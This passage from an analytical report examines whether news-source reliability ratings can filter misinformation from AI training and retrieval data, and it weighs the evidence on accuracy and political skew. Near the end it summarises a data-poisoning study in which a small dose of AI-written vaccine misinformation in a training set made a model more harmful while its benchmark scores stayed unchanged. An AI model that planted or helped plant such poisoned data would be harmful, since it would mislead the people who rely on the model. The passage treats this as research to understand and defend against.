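This is the best evidence that ratings predict accuracy, though it covers only the day's most popular articles on sites at opposite ends of the rating scale. The fact-checkers also often disagreed. They scored 0.42 on a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so other fact-checkers might have reached the opposite verdict on some articles.

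Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, also report good agreement. They labelled tweets about COVID-19 vaccines by the reliability of the news site each one linked to, and found these labels "well correlated" with human judgements of 256 test tweets and 150 others. The test made agreement more likely, because the 256 tweets matched either claims that fact-checkers had examined or stories from the Associated Press and NPR. The researchers treated those stories as reliable partly because Media Bias/Fact Check rates both outlets highly, so the test guaranteed some of the agreement. The human judgements were also of the tweet's claim, which can differ from what the linked article reports, since people can link to an accurate article to support a false claim or to a false article to debunk it.

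These studies suggest that a low threshold, which excludes only sites with a record of false stories, can remove a large share of false articles. Near the middle of the scale, where partisan outlets mix solid reporting with exaggeration, the rating is a poor predictor of whether any one article is accurate. Raters also disagree most about these sites, which is a second reason for developers not to exclude them based on a score alone.

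### Accurate articles that mislead

An article can also get every fact right and still leave readers with a false belief. In 2021, the Chicago Tribune published a story about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The death was real, but readers could easily overestimate the vaccine's risk as a result. The Tribune scores well in Lin and colleagues' combined ratings, so few filters based on source ratings would exclude the story.

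In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 links about vaccines. Unflagged sceptical content, much of it factual, did about 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as the misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. An unflagged story was less persuasive than a flagged one, but far more people saw the unflagged stories, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

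The factor of 46 doesn't apply to language models, because it depends on how many Facebook users saw each story. A page's influence in pretraining depends on how often its text appears in the training data, not on how many people read it, though popular stories may appear more often because they tend to be reprinted and quoted on many sites. The danger is probably greater in retrieval. If somebody asks whether a vaccine is safe and the search software returns three accurate stories about rare deaths, the model can quote them faithfully and still give a misleading answer. It needs a document that reports how many people were vaccinated without harm, and a source rating doesn't identify that document.

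### What a classifier learns from source labels

A developer might train a classifier to score unrated pages. The easiest way is to give every article on a rated site that site's label and train the classifier to distinguish reliable from unreliable sources by their text. Whether it can then detect false articles depends on which features of the text it learns to use.

Park and colleagues trained a classifier on their own labels for individual articles, using features such as text length, the number of question marks, emotional words and words associated with political groups. Some of the same researchers had earlier reached 87.9% accuracy with the same features and method on about 102,000 articles labelled by source. With article labels, accuracy fell to 74.5%. Some of the drop may be due to the much smaller collection, but the researchers suspect that recognising outlets was easier for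 the classifier than telling true articles from false ones by the same outlet.

The classifier's 74.5% accuracy is only slightly better than the roughly 73% it would have scored by calling every article true, since 516 of the 706 were true. (The paper's baseline of 58.9% comes from the swapped counts.) The classifier was right more often about left-leaning articles (81.5%) than right-leaning ones (65.9%), but calling every article true would have produced almost the same gap, with 80% on the left and 64% on the right.

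Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, trained a classifier on roughly 20,000 articles from eight sources that other researchers had sorted by reputation into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. They then tested it on 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election that experts had checked individually for BuzzFeed. The experts had rated 1,090 of these mostly true, but the classifier's most common label was "hoax" for every group of articles the experts had rated, including the mostly true ones.

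Torabi Asr and Taboada's classifier did better on 145 articles on many topics, linked to claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. They conclude that true and false articles are harder to tell apart when they are about the same topic. The classifier had evidently learned, at least in part, which topics and words are associated with disreputable publishers. This gives it some ability to spot articles promoting miracle cures, but is little help in deciding which of two election reports is accurate.

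More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (*Yesterday's News*, 2024) assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, labelled using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. They removed publishers' references to themselves and measured performance with a coefficient where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means no mistakes.

| Articles in the test | Score |
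|---|---|
| From the same publishers as the training articles | 0.46 |
| From publishers absent from training | 0.37 |
| From left-leaning publishers, after training on the centre and right | 0.30 |
| From right-leaning publishers, after training on the centre and left | 0.19 |

When the team trained only on the most prolific publisher in each category, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.1 to about 0.5. But recognising publishers can't be the whole explanation, because the same type of model scored only 0.18 when the researchers retrained it to name each article's publisher. The classifier must also have learned features that several unreliable publishers share, such as their subjects or tone.

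All these scores measure how well the classifier predicts a publisher's label. A high score wouldn't show that the classifier can find a false article on a reliable site, because such an article is labeled "reliable" in this data.

### Checking each document with a language model

A developer could instead have a language model check every document for accuracy. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that does this as a step towards rating whole sites. The system isn't given the site's name. It sends the article to Google to gather evidence, and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, compares the article with that evidence. The model labels the article factual if it fully agrees with the evidence, mixed if it partly agrees, and misleading otherwise. It also checks for political bias,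 propaganda and deceptive titles, using separate prompts.

On 100 articles, the model's accuracy labels correlated strongly (0.89) with the majority verdict of three human annotators. The annotators were computer science students who were given reference evidence with each article. The test shows that the model can compare a text with evidence about as well as they could, but not that the evidence was right or complete. An accurate story about a rare vaccine death would also still pass. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), which tested GPT-4 with and without web search, warns that simply scoring such systems against existing labels can lead to invalid conclusions.

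Search engines can also return bad evidence. Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to check a false article became more likely to believe it, by 5.7 percentage points in their first experiment. In their fifth, the effect appeared among people who got at least 10% of their search results from sites that NewsGuard scored below 60, but not among those who saw only sites scored above 85. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove the poor results caused the false beliefs.

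When people pasted a false article's headline or address into the search, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reputable outlets are unlikely to use. Of the searches that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that mentioned only "famine". Eldifrawi and colleagues' system puts the article itself into the search, so it may well have the same problem. Source ratings could help by limiting which sites count as evidence, even if they are too crude for judging the article.

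Predicting a site's rating from its articles is easier than predicting an article's accuracy from its site's rating, because mistakes about single articles partly cancel out. Eldifrawi and colleagues combined the labels of a site's articles, giving recent ones more weight, to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check rated the site's credibility low, medium or high. They were right for 88% of sites in their main test, and for 92% of 60 sites whose articles appeared after Llama 3.3's release. Among the errors they analysed from one round of the main test, every site had fewer than eight articles. Their method rated Fox News highly credible, though Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low, because the collection contained only one Fox article, which was factual and neutral. A developer who judges one article by its site's rating has no larger sample to offset a mistake.

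A source's rating and a check of the article predict accuracy better together than either does alone. Suppose 30% of the articles on site A and 5% of those on site B are false, and a checker misjudges 10% of true articles and 10% of false ones. The table shows the share of articles that are false in each group.

| | Unchecked | Checker passes | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 30% | 4.5% | 79% |
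| Site B | 5% | 0.6% | 32% |

An article from site A that passes the check is slightly more likely to be true than an unchecked article from site B, so excluding all of A would be wasteful. On site B, two thirds of the flagged articles are true, so the developer should check them again before dropping them. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the site. The checker would probably miss more falsehoods on a site like China Daily, where they are hard to disprove.

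A large developer could easily afford to have a small model judge each article, at least without a search for evidence. Verhoeven and colleagues had a small Llama model judge their 4.2 million articles from the opening part of each text, which took about 70 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, a billion documents would take about 17,000 processor-hours. But the small model scored only 0.25 against the publishers' labels, below the trained classifier's 0.46. A stronger model that looks up evidence for every document would cost far more, so a developer might use it only for pages from sites in the middle of the scale, where the source rating is least informative.

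## What political skew the ratings carry

People who accuse a rater of political skew can mean three different things:

- *A gap in average scores.* Sources on one side of politics score lower on average than sources on the other.
- *Unequal error rates.* When a left-leaning and a right-leaning source are equally accurate, the rater is more likely to mark down one of them.
- *Slanted criteria or coverage.* The rater applies its rules evenly, but the rules, or its choice of sites to rate, favour a kind of outlet that is more common on one side.

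Critics and defenders of NewsGuard agree that its scores show a gap between left- and right-leaning outlets, but they disagree about the cause. The cause matters to a developer because a gap that reflects real differences in accuracy is no reason to distrust the ratings.

### How a fair rater can flag the two sides unequally

Suppose a rater examines 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning sites. Ten of the left-leaning sites and 30 of the right-leaning sites are unreliable. The rater flags 90% of the unreliable sites and 10% of the reliable ones on both sides.

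| | Unreliable sites flagged | Reliable sites flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 18 |
| Right-leaning | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 34 |

The rater flags nearly twice as many right-leaning sites as left-leaning ones, although its error rates are the same for both. To flag only 18 on each side, it would have to stop flagging 16 right-leaning sites, at least nine of which would be unreliable.

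A biased rater could produce the same totals. If only 10 sites on each side were unreliable and the rater caught nine on each side, it would reach 18 flags on the left by wrongly flagging nine of the 90 reliable sites there (10%), and 34 on the right by wrongly flagging 25 of 90 (28%). Someone who knows only the totals can't tell whether the rater was biased.

### The gap in NewsGuard's scores

NewsGuard labels some sources as left-leaning or right-leaning. The summary of *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* on Fabio Giglietto's website gives an average score of 60.6 for the left-leaning sources and 26.4 for the right-leaning ones. The labels matched manual coding and Media Bias/Fact Check 83% of the time, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the 34-point gap. Since no site can score below zero, an average of 26.4 means that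 a developer who excluded sources scoring under 60 would lose at least 56% of the labelled right-leaning ones.

Only 33.4% of the sources have a political label, and few of those are outside the United States. Both averages are below the whole database's average of 63.6, so the unlabelled sites must score higher on average than the labelled ones. The comparison is therefore mostly between partisan sites, and it counts each site once, regardless of how many readers it has.

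Complexity Science Hub announced the study with a headline reporting no bias against conservative outlets. One reason for that finding was that the researchers checked by hand for American, British and German sites missing from NewsGuard and found almost none with substantial traffic. The few they found did not lean systematically to either side. This is good evidence that NewsGuard doesn't seek out bad conservative sites while ignoring bad progressive ones, at least in those three countries.

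The other reason is that right-leaning sources score lower. Lühring attributes the low American average to small partisan sites without editorial standards, and says the country is "flooded with right-wing sources" of this kind. In Germany and Austria, left-leaning sources also score nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones. Lühring's explanation for the gap is plausible, but it takes NewsGuard's criteria as the standard, so it can't show whether a right-leaning site that scores 40 publishes more false articles than a left-leaning site that scores 60.

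A reliability score can depend on practices other than accuracy, such as disclosing who funds a site. In its *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report* (2021), NewsGuard rated about 30% of the 160 local news sites it examined in the state unreliable. Most of these belonged to networks that hid their partisan funding. Metric Media, run by a conservative political consultant, had 45 sites in Pennsylvania, with names like Lehigh Times, and nearly 1,300 nationwide. On the left, the Democratic advocacy group Acronym owned Keystone Newsroom, which spent more than $1.27 million on Facebook advertisements during the 2020 election cycle. A simple average of site scores would count Metric Media 45 times and Keystone Newsroom once, regardless of how many readers each had.

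Yet all but one of the 160 sites passed the criterion on false content. NewsGuard had rated nearly 50 sites unreliable mainly for slanted coverage and for hiding who paid for it. Readers have good reason to want to know about both, but a developer who excluded these sites to remove false statements would be relying on low scores that mainly reflected other problems.

### The critics' case

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press for liberal bias, published the best-known comparison in December 2021. It looked up the NewsGuard score of each outlet on a list from AllSides, a company that sorts news outlets from left to right. The 31 outlets AllSides classed as "left" or "lean left" averaged 93, and the 24 classed as "right" or "lean right" averaged 66. These details come from ConWebWatch's *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard*, which quotes the study at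 length to attack it. The Center repeated the comparison a year later and found averages of 91 and 66, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*.

NewsGuard's Matt Skibinski replied that the Center had cherry-picked 0.7% of the roughly 7,500 sites NewsGuard had rated at the time. The Center answered that AllSides had compiled the list and classified the outlets. The small sample doesn't seem to have exaggerated the gap, which is 27 points in the Center's first comparison and 34 in the full set of labelled sources.

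The Center's sample also complicates Lühring's explanation. Its right-leaning outlets include Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Times. If the gap came only from tiny partisan sites without editors, it should mostly disappear in a list of well-known outlets like these.

The critics also cite cases in which they think NewsGuard excused serious errors by mainstream outlets. In 2022, USA Today removed 23 articles after an audit found that one of its reporters appeared to have fabricated sources. NewsGuard described the scandal in its label but left the newspaper's score at 100, which NewsBusters, the Center's own site, criticized in *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today’s Perfect Score Unchanged* (2022). BuzzFeed News also kept a score of 100 while still hosting the Steele dossier, a collection of allegations about Donald Trump and Russia that NewsBusters calls debunked.

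By contrast, The Federalist, a conservative magazine, scored 12.5. The Center says a main reason was that the magazine questioned mask mandates during the pandemic, and cites a study in which cloth masks filtered out only 37% of virus particles. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster, scored 35, partly for its claims about vaccines and COVID-19. Newsmax responded that it had strongly supported vaccines and had occasionally published medical experts who disagreed with government policy. The founder of LifeNews, an anti-abortion site that scored 30, said NewsGuard was calling the site's content false simply because NewsGuard disagreed with it.

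The critics in these cases believe that NewsGuard treats disputed claims from the right as falsehoods but proven falsehoods in the mainstream press as lapses. NewsGuard's rules could allow this, because a site fails the 22-point criterion only if it publishes false content at a level that, in NewsGuard's judgement, shows "a clear disregard for factual accuracy". People of different politics may well judge that differently. AllSides suggested that the skew could arise without bad faith, because journalists tend to lean left and most of NewsGuard's reviewers are longtime mainstream journalists.

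Some of the cases are weaker than they look. NewsGuard can pass a site that corrects major mistakes quickly and openly, so USA Today's audit counts in its favour under a rule that applies to everyone. The Federalist's score can't rest on a single dispute about masks either. With NewsGuard's current points, a site can reach exactly 12.5 only if it fails the criteria on false content, responsible reporting and deceptive headlines. NewsGuard has also marked down a prominent liberal outlet. In July 2022, it lowered MSNBC's score to five points below that of Fox News because the network did not gather and present information responsibly, as Maher (2022), in *Fox News and MSNBC ‘fail to adhere to basic journalistic standards’*, reported. (Maher had previously worked for NewsGuard.)

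The Center also compares American conservative outlets with Chinese state media. In a passage quoted in ConWebWatch's *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard, Part 2*, it notes that China's Global Times scored 39.5, while One America News, a conservative American broadcaster, scored 17.5. Several Chinese state outlets passed the criterion on false content, which One America News, Newsmax and LifeNews all failed. The objection has some merit, because falsehoods can be hard to disprove, as with China Daily. But it is evidence of leniency towards outlets in closed societies, and the same objection could be made by comparing those outlets with left-leaning American sites.

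The main weakness in the critics' case is that they compare scores without checking articles. As ConWebWatch points out, the Center never analysed the content of the low-rated conservative outlets to show they were as accurate as the high-rated liberal ones. The Center objects that Jacobin, a socialist magazine, scored 92.5, and quotes its enthusiasm for socialism as evidence, but a magazine can hold that view and still get its facts right.

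In 2022, three Republican members of Congress, Jim Banks, Virginia Foxx and Burgess Owens, cited the Center's study in letters objecting to a deal that brought NewsGuard into classrooms. By early 2025, according to one of Lühring's co-authors, the incoming Trump administration's regulators were also accusing NewsGuard of censoring conservative sites.

### The gap in other ratings

The politics of NewsGuard's staff probably don't explain the whole gap, because Ad Fontes has a gap too, even though it balances its panels of analysts politically. It rates 29% of right-leaning outlets low and only 2.9% of left-leaning ones, according to Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*. The Media Research Center found that Ad Fontes rated 64% of left-leaning outlets and 32% of right-leaning ones as reliable, as reported in The Daily Wire's *Media ratings firm trying to influence what news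 sites you visit*.

Ad Fontes Media tentatively suggests two explanations for the gap. The first is that most journalists lean left, leaving too few who lean right. The second is that right-leaning outlets publish less about science, culture and international affairs. If the second explanation is correct, part of the gap reflects which subjects outlets cover. An outlet that added careful science reporting to its political coverage would raise its average rating without becoming more accurate about politics.

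A developer couldn't avoid the political skew by asking a language model for ratings, because seven of the nine models that Yang and Menczer tested gave ratings that favoured left-leaning outlets even more than the experts' ratings did.

### Judgements that don't depend on experts

Several researchers have replaced professional raters with ordinary people to test whether the two sides really differ. The university press release *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* of 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 American election. Half had used the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump hashtag group and 4.5% of the Biden hashtag group.

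Mosleh and four co-authors examined the news links these users had shared in the month before the election. They scored 60 news sites using trust ratings from eight professional fact-checkers and, separately, from politically balanced groups of laypeople. With either set of ratings, the Trump supporters had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A politically neutral rule against sharing such links would therefore have led Twitter to suspend more Trump supporters, as in the invented example above. The researchers stress that this shows only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias, not that Twitter was neutral.

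The result also held with all-Republican panels, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, a short summary of the paper. That seems to conflict with Wenzel Neves and colleagues' survey, in which Republicans' trust did not track Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. The difference is probably due to the choice of sites, since Mosleh's 60 included fake news sites, which many Republicans presumably distrust too, while the survey covered only well-known outlets. If so, both parties might accept a filter that removed only the worst sites, but they would not both accept one that kept some major outlets and removed others.

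Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts with news links on seven social media platforms in January 2024. The further right a platform's news leaned, the lower its average quality, with a correlation of −0.93. They measured quality with the combined expert scores from Lin and colleagues, so expert bias could also produce this result. But Mosleh and colleagues argue that such bias is unlikely, because ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople correlate very highly with ratings from both fact-checkers and NewsGuard.

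A high correlation between raters doesn't rule out political bias, because it mostly reflects the large differences between good and terrible sites and can easily hide a moderate penalty on one side. Suppose site quality has a standard deviation of 25 points, half the sites lean right, and quality is unrelated to politics. A rater who measured quality perfectly but then took 10 points off every right-leaning site would still have a correlation of 0.98 with an unbiased rater. Yet at a threshold of 60, that rater would fail every right-leaning site whose true quality was between 60 and 70.

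*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) studies Community Notes instead of using site ratings. In this system, X users propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users vote on whether each note is helpful. X rates a note as helpful only if users who usually disagree with one another endorse it, so partisans on one side can't easily get a note approved alone.

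The researchers collected 218,382 notes that users had proposed between January 2023 and June 2024 on English-language posts, and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Of these, 10.4% were rated helpful, compared with 6.8% of the notes on posts by Democrats. In total, 13,658 of the notes rated helpful were on Republican posts and 5,911 were on Democratic posts, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. When the researchers used only one of their two methods for inferring party from connections, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method.

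Renault and colleagues also checked whether the imbalance arose because Republicans post more, or because Democrats dominate Community Notes and target their opponents. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats wrote more than Republicans. The imbalance was also larger among approved notes than among proposed ones. If Democrats targeting their opponents had caused it, requiring agreement across the political divide should have made it smaller.

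The gap was widest for health, where 82% of the posts with approved notes came from Republicans. NewsGuard's critics also complain most about health, and health news gets lower scores in all nine countries Lühring and her colleagues studied. Right-leaning health claims may therefore deserve low ratings more often than left-leaning ones, though a rater could still have treated some open questions as settled, as the critics say happened with masks.

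These studies make it hard to believe that expert bias explains the whole difference in ratings between the two sides. But they don't show how large the gap between outlets should be, such as whether The Federalist deserves 12.5 points or 40. Renault and colleagues studied posts by individuals, many of which contain no news link. Mosleh's four-to-one ratio depends on which sites Trump supporters chose to share, so a few popular but inaccurate sites could produce it even if most conservative outlets were accurate.

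### Rules that suit large newsrooms

A rater can apply the same rules to everyone and still favour one kind of outlet. NewsGuard gives 12.5 points for correcting errors, and to earn them a site normally has to publish at least one correction a year. If a careful site with two writers publishes 100 articles a year, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that needs correcting, the site has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of having nothing to correct that year and could lose the points as a result. A newspaper with the same error rate and 10,000 articles a year would have about 100 errors to correct and would almost certainly keep the points. NewsGuard makes an exception for sites in their first year, but not for older sites that are small and accurate.

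Other criteria can lower the score further. If the two writers also don't state their political outlook and don't properly disclose who owns, edits and writes the site, the score falls to 57.5. A developer using a threshold of 60 would drop a site where at most one article in 100 that year was false, and possibly none.

These rules rarely seem to push conventional local newspapers below the threshold. In NewsGuard's Pennsylvania sample, 55% of the sites failed to disclose their ownership and financing adequately, including at least 40 of the roughly 112 that NewsGuard considered credible. Those 112 still averaged 93.4. Complexity Science Hub also reports that local news scores higher than any other category in Austria, Germany, France and Italy, so being small is not enough to earn a low rating. The sites most at risk of a low rating are independent ones run by a few people, who may publish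 under pseudonyms and have a strong point of view.

Whether this creates a political skew depends on which side has more such sites. Lühring's account suggests that the right does in the United States. Anyone with NewsGuard's full data could test how much the rules matter by comparing how often left-leaning and right-leaning sites pass just the 22-point criterion on false content. If the gap between the two sides were much smaller on that criterion than in the overall ratings, most of the overall gap would come from transparency and editorial practices. If the gap were the same, transparency could not be the main cause, but the analysts might still be judging false content unevenly.

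### Comparing equally accurate outlets

None of these studies can establish whether NewsGuard or any other rater makes more errors on one political side than the other, because that requires a measure of the outlets' accuracy that is independent of their ratings. A proper test would pair left-leaning and right-leaning outlets of similar size that cover similar subjects, and draw articles from each at random. Coders from both sides of politics would then check the articles without knowing who published them. If right-leaning outlets got lower scores than left-leaning outlets with the same share of false articles, the rater would be biased against the right. Park and colleagues came closest to running this test but had too few outlets to settle the question.

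For such a test, coders would need to check about 430 articles from each outlet to have an 80% chance of telling an outlet with 5% false articles from one with 10%, at the usual standard of statistical significance. For 20 pairs of outlets, that comes to more than 17,000 articles. Researchers could check fewer if they compared only the averages for each side, but then they couldn't tell which outlets had the wrong score. AI developers already hold many of the articles and could pay for the checking, so they are better placed than most academics to run the test before they adopt a rater's scores.

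## What removing low-rated sources from pretraining data would do

Developers already filter out most web text before pretraining. The effect of also removing low-rated sources would depend on how much unreliable text remains after that filtering and how strongly it influences the finished model.

### How a web crawl becomes training text

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that dates back to 2008 and isn't filtered for quality. Refined versions of it supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

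Developers often begin filtering pretraining data with a blocklist of web addresses, compiled mainly to keep out pornography and fraud. Because the list already blocks whole domains, a developer could exclude low-rated news sites by adding them to it.

The next filters look at the text itself. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several standard filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how many tokens remained. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.)

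| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a small classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two occurrences of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters above and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages left after duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

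Duplicate removal and the quality classifier together discard about five sixths of the text that passed the earlier rules. Duplicate removal is often incomplete. FineWeb, for example, a widely used open dataset of more than 15 trillion English tokens, removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times.

The developer then mixes the web text with other material in chosen proportions. The original LLaMA's training data was 82% web text and 4.5% each of Wikipedia, books and code, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). Choosing these proportions already weights data by source, although the whole web counts as a single source.

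None of the filters that Mohri and colleagues describe uses site reliability ratings. Developers of the older models in Longpre and colleagues' overview selected data for quality with either simple rules or classifiers. Leading companies disclose little about their current training data, so outsiders can't rule out that one uses ratings privately, although NewsGuard said no AI company had licensed its ratings of domestic news sites. China Daily's article about the railway line would probably pass every step in the table because it is fluent English in the style of a news report, and a false story in the same style probably would too.

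### What quality classifiers measure

A quality classifier could make reliability ratings redundant if it already favoured accurate sources. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested this by rebuilding the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl, then used it to score new documents by how closely they resembled the first group.

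The researchers used this filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets it rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.085). With that many articles, this p-value implies that the share passing the filter would have differed between the groups by no more than about two percentage points at any threshold.

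The filter responded much more to subject and style. Among opinion pieces in American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher. In a set of English exam essays, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the human examiners' grade did.

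Newer classifiers also measure qualities other than accuracy. FineWeb-Edu, for example, is the subset of FineWeb that scored at least 3 for educational value on a scale of 0 to 5. A language model scored about half a million snippets, and a smaller model trained on those scores rated the rest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb that meets this standard rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Yet between the first FineWeb release of 2020 and one from 2025, the share of tokens from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. A dataset can therefore improve on its developer's measure of quality while its share of reliable news falls.

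This is a point in favour of using ratings. Whatever their faults, they carry information about sources that the usual filters lack.

### How much of a crawl the ratings cover

Almost all the domains in a crawl would have no rating. NewsGuard rates roughly 35,000 sources. Even if all of them were among the million most visited websites, they would make up only 3.5% of those sites, and a crawl reaches far more than a million.

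Counting rated domains understates how much text the ratings cover, because a few large sites publish a great deal. Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, which consists of pages that were popular on Reddit. They found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supply 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian supplying the most. A news rater could therefore cover much of a dataset like that.

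A general crawl contains much less news. The outlets with high factual ratings supply 0.26% of recent FineWeb tokens. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media, including both public broadcasters such as the BBC and government-controlled outlets, account for 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages. If low-rated news sites supplied another 0.3%, excluding them would remove about 45 billion of 15 trillion tokens, which the developer could easily replace.

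Such a small share could still matter, because unreliable sites concentrate on certain subjects. Chinese state media are an example. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper that Fortune reported on, searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX for long passages shared with news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. It found matches in 1.64% of all documents, but in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Overall, there were 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia.

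### The missing experiment

The obvious way to test exclusion is to train one model on data that includes low-rated sources and another on the same data without them, then compare how truthful the models are. No such experiment appears to have been published. A good one would include a third model, trained after removing the same amount of randomly chosen news, to separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of having less news. It would also need questions about subjects on which low-rated sites often make false claims, since a general knowledge test might miss the difference.

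The closest evidence comes from experiments that added bad or slanted text to training data, and from others that filtered text by standards other than reliability ratings. These experiments suggest a partial answer.

### Whether a little false text can do harm

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, put false medical articles into the Pile, an open training dataset. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took about 2,000 AI-written articles and increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

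This seems to support excluding low-rated sites. Suppose they supply 0.3% of a dataset, and 1% of their text is vaccine misinformation. That misinformation would make up 0.003% of the dataset, three times the dose in the experiment. Removing nine tenths of it would bring it well below that dose.

But the experiment simulated an attack, and an attacker wouldn't need a site with a low rating. A new domain has no rating, so exclusion would catch it only if the developer also dropped unrated sites, which make up most of the web. Ratings also wouldn't help much with false material in respected collections. Most mentions of medical concepts in the Pile come from PubMed, the US government's archive of medical research, which any rater would presumably score highly. Alber and colleagues' remedy was to check the model's output against a database of known medical relationships. This caught about 92%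 of the harmful answers, although roughly one in five of the answers it flagged were harmless.

A model is also less likely to learn a false claim when its training data contains plenty of true text on the subject. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and used GPT-5 mini to check whether each one supported or contradicted the correct answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio was also above ten to one in astronomy, biology and world religions. In these subjects, training data drawn from Common Crawl will therefore mostly support the right answer, with or without a filter.

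Rumours are different because unreliable sources often cover them more than reliable ones do. If 30 pages repeat an invented story about a vaccine, 10 pages debunk it, and 25 of the 30 are on low-rated sites, exclusion leaves five pages that repeat the story and 10 that debunk it. Most of the remaining pages then debunk the story, though the filter removed only a tiny part of the dataset. If exclusion makes models more truthful, the gain should be largest on subjects like this.

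### Whether excluding a domain removes its text

Text from an unreliable source often reaches a dataset through other sites. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated news were on a known government or news domain. The rest were on other sites, where people and organisations had copied or quoted the material.

Excluding all of those known domains would therefore leave 88% of the matching documents in place. If the same proportion held for the political subject with the highest match rate, exclusion would cut the share of matching documents on that subject from 24% to about 22%. The government also has commercial newspapers print its scripts, so even a complete list of state-run outlets would miss some of the original articles.

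As a partial remedy, a developer could collect articles from low-rated sites and use deduplication software to delete close copies of them wherever they appeared. But a shared passage doesn't show that a page is unreliable, because a fact-check may quote a false story at length and a reputable newspaper may print the same accurate agency report as a disreputable one. The developer would have to judge the matching pages individually.

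Waight and colleagues also tested whether training on state-coordinated text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued pretraining it on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or random CulturaX pages containing neither kind of news. They then asked questions about China in Chinese and compared the answers with those of the original model.

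After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democratic country, not an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 random pages both described it as an autocracy.

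The scripted and unscripted news articles in the comparison all came from state-controlled outlets and covered the same events, so the wording or slant of the scripted ones must have had an effect of its own. But the researchers measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate they were. They also added the articles at the end of training, to a model trained on little other Chinese text, so removing the same articles from a full dataset might change the answers much less.

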